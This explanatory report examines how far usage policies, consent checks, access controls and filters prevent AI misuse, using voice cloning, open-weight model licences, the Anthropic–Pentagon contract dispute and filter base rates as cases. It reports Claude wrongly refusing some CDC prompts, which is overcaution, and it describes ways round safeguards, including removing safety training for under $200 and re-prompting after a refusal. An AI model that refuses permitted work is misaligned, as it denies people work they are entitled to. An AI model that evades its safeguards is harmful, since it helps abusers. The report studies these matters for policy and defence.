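# What usage restrictions and consent checks can and cannot prevent in AI misuse

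## What are usage restrictions and consent checks, and what are they meant to stop?

Usage restrictions and consent checks are measures that companies use to keep people from doing harm with AI systems. A company may write rules about what its customers can do, build limits into the product, choose who gets an account, or hold an action back until a particular person agrees to it. These measures are mainly meant to stop misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from malfunctions, where the system itself goes wrong, and from systemic risks that come with wide adoption. Misuse includes fraud with cloned voices, blackmail with faked pictures, and sexual images of people who never agreed to them. Reported incidents have risen significantly since 2021, but there is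 little systematic data on how often these crimes happen or how serious they are, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to come forward.

### A stranger's voice

ElevenLabs sells voice cloning software, which produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, and its product uses all the main measures. Suppose somebody has two minutes of a stranger talking and wants to use the software to copy the voice. Four measures could hinder them.

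A usage policy is a set of written rules, usually part of a contract or licence, on what people may do with an AI system. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated on 9 October 2026, applies to everyone who uses the service, including people who reach it through another company's app, and treats failed attempts as violations. If ElevenLabs notices a violation, it can delete content, suspend or close accounts, and pass information to the police. The policy can't stop someone from making a copy of another person's voice, and it mainly deters people who want to keep their account.

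A technical restriction is a limit that the company builds into the product. ElevenLabs, according to its *Safety* page, blocks the cloning of celebrities and other high-risk voices. A block like this doesn't rely on the customer's promises, but a person with no public profile is unlikely to be on a list of protected voices. Chatbots and image generators have technical restrictions too. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period, lists training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model produces, and removing harmful material from the training data.

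Companies also use access control, a rule about who may use a system or capability, and enforce it through accounts, identity checks or location. ElevenLabs vets customers at sign-up, and government bodies need its written approval before they use the service. Price is not much of a barrier, since a reporter for GZERO Media paid $22 for a plan that included the company's professional cloning. Microsoft is stricter with its own product, custom neural voice. Its *Limited Access* terms require customers to register and to use each voice only for purposes that Microsoft approved at registration.

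The last measure is the consent check, which lets an action proceed only after a named person has agreed to it. ElevenLabs uses a weak check for quick voice clones and a strong one for professional clones. According to Limebear's *Voice cloning API*, a guide on the company's site, a quick clone takes one or two minutes of audio and is ready in seconds, and the customer only has to attest that they have consent. A professional clone takes at least 30 minutes of audio and usually three to six hours of processing, and the speaker must also record a specific statement. Customers can make professional clones only of themselves. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* says that even a friend's permission isn't enough.

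The stranger therefore has decent protection against the better voice copy but little against the quick one, for which the service relies only on the customer's word. ElevenLabs acknowledges on its safety page that safeguards will sometimes block honest customers and miss malicious ones.

Other companies emphasize different safeguards. OpenAI lets only eligible customers copy a voice from a recording. The speaker must read a fixed consent sentence aloud. The upload fails if they depart from the script, and the system rejects a sample from a different speaker. OpenAI also has a tool that creates a voice from a written description. This tool is open to everyone who builds on OpenAI's models and needs no consent recording, but the company has a written rule against asking it to imitate a named person. The voice company Speechify used to accept a full name and an email address as evidence of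 consent. It stopped doing so on 23 September 2026 and now requires proof that the speaker agreed, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*.

### Developer, deployer, user and third party

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer builds the model into a product or operation and runs it. The user makes the request. The affected third party has no account, has accepted no terms, and may not know the system exists. In the example, the affected third parties are the stranger and whoever answers the phone and hears the stranger's voice asking for money.

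ElevenLabs is both developer and deployer when somebody uses its website. When a start-up adds ElevenLabs' voice cloning to its own app, the start-up is the deployer, and ElevenLabs no longer deals directly with the user. Limebear advises such companies to build a way to collect consent into their own products. Microsoft's customers must warrant that they have the speaker's explicit written permission. In both arrangements, the developer leaves much of the checking to the deployer and largely relies on the deployer's assurance about the result.

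The law defines similar terms differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses "provider" for anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That exception matters a great deal for misuse. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is plainly a user, but it is hard to see how they could be a deployer, so the Act's duties for deployers would not apply to them.

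### From capability to harm

The stage at which a measure acts matters as much as its type. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe a sequence called the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the capability to do harm, then misuses it, and the harm reaches its victims by some route. Other people then respond by punishing the perpetrator, compensating the victim or changing the rules.

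Each stage allows a different kind of intervention. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's shorter account of the same work, uses pornographic deepfakes as an example. A developer can block its image generator from producing sexual images, which removes the capability. A social media platform can identify the images and keep people from sharing them, which limits the harm. After the harm is done, the company can revoke the culprit's access and the courts can punish them.

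*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into more stages, namely development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Diffusion means the capability becoming available to users. In the paper's example, the use is a criminal writing phishing emails with a model, the initial harm is the criminal getting into a company's confidential files, and the impact is whatever follows from selling them. For the cloned voice, the use would be the phone call, the initial harm would be a bank transfer, and the impact might be a pensioner losing their savings.

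Technical restrictions, access controls and consent checks all act before the person has the cloned voice. (Anderljung and Hazell call the first two "usage restrictions" and "user restrictions".) A usage policy can act both before and after. The threat of losing an account, or of prosecution, may deter somebody beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues make this point about penalties in general, which authorities impose after the harm but which deter people before the use. If the threat fails, the policy still has to be enforced, and enforcement can come late.

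In January 2024, a fake recording of Joe Biden urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the creator had used ElevenLabs' technology. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024) that ElevenLabs suspended the account once the recording had been traced to its creator. The suspension could keep that account from making another recording, but it came after voters had already heard this one.

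None of the four measures acts between the fake call and the money leaving the account. Stopping the fraud at that stage falls to banks, phone companies, detection software and the victim's own suspicion, and the evidence on suspicion is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another study, on video, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated clips that people identified correctly from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

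This is a large part of the case for acting early. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act late where that works, because a bank that stops a fraudulent transfer obstructs fewer honest people than a company that restricts a whole capability. They accept early restrictions when the harm is severe, later measures are weak, or the restriction can be narrowly aimed. They also point out that doing harm usually requires things unrelated to AI. A design for a new poison is dangerous only if somebody can make the poison, and the controls that accompany the Chemical Weapons Convention focus much more on chemicals and their precursors than on knowledge. Similarly, a phone scammer needs a way to receive the money.

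### Where the bad faith lies

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. The EU's AI Act uses a broader term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers any use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not anyone means harm. The broader definition is more useful for judging safeguards, since careless people click through the same policies and consent screens as fraudsters.

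Very different people can make the same cloned voice. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) argue in *The PPOu Framework*, which sets out a method for estimating the likelihood of malicious use, that this likelihood depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved as well as on the model. These traits are hard to determine, especially because people who misuse a system try to hide what they are doing. For safeguards, the most important difference between people is whether they are acting in bad faith.

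| Kind of misuse | Who acts in bad faith | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless use | Nobody | A firm clones a former employee's voice for a training video and never thinks to ask |
| Opportunist user | A user who takes an easy chance | Pupils use a "nudify" app on photos of their classmates |
| Determined user | A user who plans the harm and will work for it | Fraudsters impersonate an executive to obtain a transfer of millions |
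| Dishonest deployer | The organisation or person running the system | The makers of DeepNude offer an app whose purpose is to undress people in photos |
| State | A government or one of its agencies | Chinese authorities use face and voice recognition in the persecution of Uyghurs |

The careless firm is a made-up example. The pupils and the fraudsters come from incidents in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Anderljung and Hazell discuss DeepNude and the surveillance of Uyghurs.

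An opportunist and a determined user may send the same first request, but after a refusal the opportunist mostly gives up, while the determined user tries again with a lie or goes to another service. A dishonest deployer differs from both because it runs the consent screen and keeps the records. The usual sanctions may have little effect on a state. ElevenLabs' approval rule can exclude a government agency that applies for an account under its own name, but a government that builds its own recognition system has no supplier's terms to break.

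### When a safeguard prevents a harm

A safeguard prevents a harm only if two conditions hold:

1. The harm has to pass through the safeguard, so that there is no other way to bring it about.
2. The person causing the harm must be unable to satisfy the safeguard dishonestly.

ElevenLabs' attestation for quick clones fails the second condition, because anyone willing to defraud a pensioner would also make a false declaration. A recorded statement is much better. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, proposed a "voice consent gate", in which the cloning model won't start until the speaker has read out a newly generated sentence agreeing to the cloning. Hugging Face admits that this is not foolproof, since the voice reading the sentence could itself be synthetic.

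Even a perfect recording check would not guarantee the first condition. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and a fraudster needs only one. Speechify's new check makes it harder to deceive Speechify, but does not stop the same person from using another service. The problem is worse with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, without passing its account checks. Clifford cites a study, now some years old, in which researchers undid the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200.

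This is a strict test, and a measure that fails it can still do some good. ElevenLabs says it aims to maximise "friction for bad actors", and Anderljung and Hazell argue that it is worth reducing the number of people who can cause a harm even if some will get round the restriction. Whether a safeguard passes also depends on who is using the service. A fraudster will falsely declare that they have consent without a second thought, but the same consent requirement might prompt the careless firm to call its former employee and ask.

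## What does a written usage policy prevent?

A usage policy blocks nothing by itself, and it affects only people who know the rules and have some reason to follow them. It tells honest customers about rules they could not guess, since many go further than the law. It also gives a company grounds to close an account without much argument, and it establishes in advance who is to blame. For example, a lender that promised human review of every rejected loan and then skipped it has broken its promise to the developer as well as wronged the applicant. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, take the usual legal form. They are a contract that includes the usage policy, and people agree to both by using the service.

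### What Anthropic bans and what it allows on conditions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who use it through another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms.

Claude's usage policy lists outright bans under fifteen headings, which apply to all users. Some cover acts that are crimes almost everywhere, such as making malware, forging identity documents or producing sexual images of children. Others cover things that are often legal, such as using Claude for erotic chats, for designing weapons, or for training another AI model on its output without permission. Police forces may not use it to decide whom to investigate or arrest. The policy also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

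The usage policy bans impersonating a real person to mislead others and making intimate images of people who haven't consented. The second ban also covers tools designed to make such images, so a programmer who asks Claude to write code for a "nudify" app breaches the policy before anyone uploads a photo.

Whether a use is banned or permitted often depends on whether someone has given permission. Searching a company's network for security holes is allowed only with the owner's authorisation. Tracking a person's movements or communications is forbidden unless that person has agreed, as bank customers do when they accept fraud monitoring. These rules are easy to write but much harder to apply, because the permission is usually given outside the conversation.

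Anthropic allows a second group of uses on conditions. These uses fall in eleven areas where a bad recommendation can damage someone's life, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. If a letting agency uses Claude to rank rental applications, for example, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before the agency acts on it, and the agency must tell the applicants that it used AI. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for paying only part of the claim.

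Similar conditions apply when Claude controls machinery that could injure people. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. Requiring such limits is one of the more valuable things a written policy can do, because a deployer who complies builds a technical restriction that works even if people forget the policy.

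The conditions are meant to prevent carelessness, and they probably work best on organisations with lawyers and something to lose. Anthropic can't easily verify that customers meet them. It may see the letting agency's prompts, but it doesn't see whether anyone at the agency read the ranking before the rejections went out.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy which incidents led to which rules. Some clauses are so specific that somebody had probably tried what they forbid. One forbids setting up networks of supposedly unrelated websites so that AI systems will repeat their claims, and another forbids reselling access to Claude by routing requests through consumer subscriptions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced an earlier revision, gave more general reasons, including user feedback, new regulation, the company's enforcement priorities and rapid advances in models'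 ability to act as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision.

Anthropic has a team that monitors use to enforce the policy. It can warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Returning under a new account after a ban also violates the policy, but that rule is unlikely to deter someone who was banned for fraud.

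The written rules and the technical restrictions don't match exactly. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block people who have broken no rule, and it lets some vetted customers apply for looser filters. Filters are also unlikely to detect some violations, such as a ranking of tenants that nobody will review.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A developer can close a customer's account without going to court, but it needs a court to award damages or order the customer to stop. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, found that no developer had yet sought either remedy to enforce its terms of use, although people break them all the time. They think the companies haven't sued because they might lose. They don't think cost is the reason,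 since some of the companies are among the largest in the world.

Copyright may not support the usage restrictions in a model's licence. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so it depends on there being an owner. AI companies generally claim no ownership of what their models produce. They have a somewhat better claim to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. But a court might decide that weights are purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect such things. People who download the weights would then need no permission to copy them, and breaking the licence's conditions wouldn't infringe copyright.

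A company could still rely on contract law, since a promise can be binding even if nobody owns anything. But in the United States, contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how far preemption goes, and some will not enforce a term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Preemption most threatens terms that forbid training a competing model on a company's outputs. A ban on harassment looks much less like a copyright claim, and Henderson and Lemley expect such terms to fare better than anti-competitive ones.

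A valid contract also binds only the people who made it. If a user posts Claude's output on a public website, a stranger who copies it has made no agreement with Anthropic.

Henderson and Lemley expect limited help from the two federal statutes that might fill the gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it is of little use if the work has no copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers access to computers without authorisation. That makes it hard to apply to a paying customer who asks for something forbidden but has a valid password, or to somebody running a downloaded model on their own computer.

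Licence terms have not stopped many people from using Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, to make sexual images of people who have not consented. Almost all of its licences contain terms that would rule out such images, but no developer has sued the people who made them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued people who ran websites based on altered open models. That claim rested on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not need to rely on the developer's licence.

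Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and to restrict those by statute. They give reasons to be glad that many private terms may be unenforceable, since such terms discourage good-faith research, hold back competitors and give companies something close to copyright in material they don't own. A statute also applies to people who never accepted anyone's terms. They concede that this approach would leave developers with even fewer tools against misuse.

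Some laws rely on private contract terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to put a hidden marker in AI-generated content and to make their licensees agree by contract to keep it working. A company that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence might achieve nothing if its validity is doubtful, but the Act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, so the legal force comes from the statute.

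How much this argument weakens a usage policy depends on where the model runs. The company behind a hosted service such as Claude or ChatGPT can stop serving a customer, which is its main sanction, even if no court would award it damages. Large firms also tend to keep to contracts that nobody has tested in court, because a dispute with a supplier is expensive whoever wins. These points have much less weight for a model that people download.

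### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers usually release open-weight models with a licence, and some add a usage policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of the 500 models, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 referred to a usage policy.

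Most of the models (61.4%) came with a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use, change and pass on the model for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field of activity, so a licence that bans weapons work doesn't meet it.

The best-known model families handle the problem differently. The first four rows come from Chae and colleagues, and the Stable Diffusion entry is based on the licence that Henderson and Lemley cited in 2024.

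| Model family | Licence | Where the use restrictions are |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own community licence | In a usage policy that forms part of the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Custom licence | In a separate policy that the model cards mention |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own agreement for most models; MIT, plus the original model's licence, for the distilled ones | In an attachment to DeepSeek's agreement |
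| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, occasionally MIT | In a separate policy that the model cards do not mention |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | Custom licence | In the licence |

(A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the output of a larger one.)

Qwen has the weakest arrangement, and it accounted for 19.2% of the 500 models. Its Apache 2.0 licence gives broad rights to anyone who obtains the model, without requiring them to accept anything. Alibaba's policy is a separate document, so a developer could build a product on Qwen without learning that the policy exists. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company only links to and that the user had no real notice of. Even a user who read the policy could argue that the licence already allowed what the policy forbids.

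Meta's terms are stronger because the restrictions are part of the licence. In 2024, when a US Commerce Department agency asked about the effects of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, part of Meta's public answer was that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses.

Meta would have had difficulty knowing whether anybody complied. The developer of a downloaded model doesn't receive users' prompts and has no account to suspend. Chae and colleagues list this among the reasons such policies are doubtful even where they may be legally valid. A developer is likely to hear of a breach only if the results surface and somebody traces them to the model. Chae and colleagues propose standard usage policies and licences designed for open-weight models. These would address the missing notice and the contradictory documents, but a user could still break even the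 clearest licence in private.

### A customer that refuses the terms

Even if a company has never released a model to the public, it can be just as unable to see how a customer uses it on closed systems. Anthropic was in this position with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Under its public policy, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. By January 2026, the terms for the department's work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining bans were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

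The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Compliance depended on the department keeping its word, because Anthropic, which supplied the model, could not see the department's prompts, change the model once it was running or shut it down. The version of Claude for national security users included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

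The dispute began in autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include similar language in every contract for AI services.

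On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth also threatened to do nearly the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March.

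Anthropic's case for the two bans was partly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

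The department's objection was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the bans stopped nothing the department wanted to do but still gave a supplier a say in lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defended the department on similar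 grounds, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In the August order, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed to Michael's email to Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, which said "I think we are very close here". She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

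The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the opinion, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

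That worry fits technical restrictions better than contract terms, because a trained refusal might stop a model in the middle of an operation and a contract clause can't. A mild version of this had already happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, which should catch many such refusals, though perhaps not all.

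On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing when it was updated in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is void and the other stands. The department has been removing Claude from its systems, and a government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the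 Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

Anthropic kept its two bans and lost most of the Pentagon's business. Hegseth had told the company in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. As the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A supplier's written limit can therefore keep its model out of a particular use if the customer honours it, but a government with other suppliers can still pursue that use. If the other contracts allow "any lawful use", as Hegseth ordered, the law is the only limit. Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had been written without AI in mind.

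## Can a system tell harmful use from legitimate use by the request alone?

A system can recognize some harmful requests from the text alone because almost nobody has a good reason to make them, but an honest person and a criminal would word many other requests the same way. Unlike the contract terms in the Pentagon dispute, trained refusals and filters don't depend on the customer keeping a promise. But they do rely on text the customer writes, so the customer can disguise a harmful request as a legitimate one.

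### How refusals and filters decide

A model learns when to refuse during training. The developer rewards it for helping with some requests and declining others, and it learns which features of a conversation go with which response. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists factors that should count, including how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and whether the information is freely available anyway. For example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to somebody who says they want to kill their sister with it.

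Few people state a harmful purpose in their request. Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, so Anthropic wants it to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and pick the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or careful, and Claude should probably answer. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the help. This method sets how much help people with bad intentions may get so that everyone else can get it too, but it doesn't identify who those people are.

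A filter, or classifier, is a separate system that checks what users type, what the model produces, or both. Developers train many filters on labelled examples, but some work directly from a written policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes one that receives the policy along with the message and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. A company can then change its rules without retraining the filter. This turns a usage policy into a technical restriction, but only for rules that people break in the text the filter checks.

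Most requests are harmless, and some, such as a request for sexual images of children, are harmful whoever makes them. Others are dual-use, meaning that the answer would serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They may be planning a Fourth of July show or building explosives.

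Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 were meant to block. It prohibited writing ransomware and allowed fixing known security holes. "High-risk dual use" covered work such as breaking into a network, which is usually a crime but is legitimate when the owner has hired someone to test the network's security. According to Anthropic, whether such work is harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The filter could not reliably determine either, so Anthropic blocked the whole category until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. It also blocked a large fraction of the low-risk category as a "safety margin", knowing that many of those requests were innocent.

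### The missing context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better training can't solve this problem, because whether a use is safe depends on its context, and a person who wants to misuse a model can leave that context out.

Phishing is a clear example of harmful use that a request alone may not reveal. A phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, but so do plenty of real emails. The malicious part is the attachment or linked page, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse legitimate ones too. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask chatbots about security, found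 a similar overlap among real users. It points out that the same model may polish a scammer's email and draft a reply for someone who is deliberately wasting the scammer's time.

Similarly, a disinformation campaign could use even a model that never produced a false sentence. The model could summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

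Their biology example holds up less well today. They argued that information about making pathogens was already online, that the hard parts were materials and laboratory work, and that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts it had banned, Anthropic accepts that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models. A model's help may therefore matter now, even though most of the questions would still be about ordinary biology.

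Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where an attacker uses the model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think it is easier to judge an account than a single request. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries together, and may have an actual attack as evidence of their purpose, but by then the model has already answered them.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that when a request is harmless from one person and harmful from another, any refusal line turns away some legitimate users and lets some adversaries through. Moving the line reduces one error only by increasing the other. Developers can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, but this also denies it to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. Refusals and filters are more selective and can take a user's circumstances into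 account, but they generally infer those circumstances from the request, where the user can make them up.

Users can also split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. Anthropic banned an account that was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, and describes the account's requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers as "individually mundane". Wybitul proposes keeping the filter but adding verified credentials, so that only users with relevant credentials get answers in risky fields such as advanced virology.

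### Content with almost no honest use

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model needs no context to refuse. Their essay originally listed sexual images of non-consenting adults as another exception, but they withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has consented. The only way to refuse all such images is to refuse all nudes. Many developers do that, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile because refusing nudes burdens honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

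That concession is bigger than the essay's title suggests. It means that a filter can prevent much harm without information about who is asking, as long as the category has few honest uses or people can manage without them. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

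Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* applies the idea to hacking. It reserves the "prohibited" label for activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and security professionals can't lift the block through the company's standard application process. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of getting past security software, but it blocks them because attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do. The category therefore reflects a judgement that hindering attackers justifies hindering some legitimate security testing.

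### Answering part of the question

A model can give a partial answer instead of a full one or a refusal. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completion" training, which focuses more on whether the answer is safe and less on guessing what the user intends. Someone who asks about fireworks might get the general principles without the details that would help them build a bomb.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well twenty models tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. They wrote each of 115 tasks as a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request, keeping the task and the level of detail the same. They also reworded every dual-use request four times. Unsafe answers scored zero, and safe ones scored up to 1 for helpfulness. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across all twenty was 0.42. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since models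 can often do little to help safely with a malicious request. But the average on dual-use requests alone was only 0.48.

Small changes in wording often made a safe dual-use answer unsafe. Vague answers were also unsafe surprisingly often, because they could still reveal how something works and where it is weak. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it.

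The exact scores deserve some caution because AI models generated the requests and another model graded the answers, although human annotators checked the requests. The leading companies have also released stronger models since then. The instability is harder to dismiss, because real users also reword their requests. In one case in Anthropic's September report, Claude refused to write a report for a user connected to Chinese police work. The user prompted it again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

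Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), an exploratory case study, warns that a model can decline a request and give detailed guidance in the same response.

### Why most flagged requests may be innocent

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that people send a model 10 million dual-use requests, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

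If 1,000 of 10 million requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones will flag 950 malicious requests and 99,990 legitimate ones. Of these 100,940 flagged requests, 0.94% are malicious. Blocking them all would turn away about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one stopped, and 50 malicious requests would still get through.

The same filter gives very different results in a narrow category of requests that few honest people have reason to make. The right-hand column of the table shows the results for 10,000 such requests, if half are malicious.

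| | Broad dual-use category | Narrow category |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious requests | 1,000 (0.01%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Malicious requests flagged | 950 | 4,750 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 99,990 | 50 |
| Malicious share of all flags | 0.94% | 99% |

The right-hand column has the same filter but a different base rate, the share of requests that are malicious. If that share is *p*, the share of flagged requests that are malicious is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). It reaches one half when about one request in 96 is malicious. To reach one half in the broad category, the filter would have to cut its false alarms from one legitimate request in 100 to about one in 10,500.

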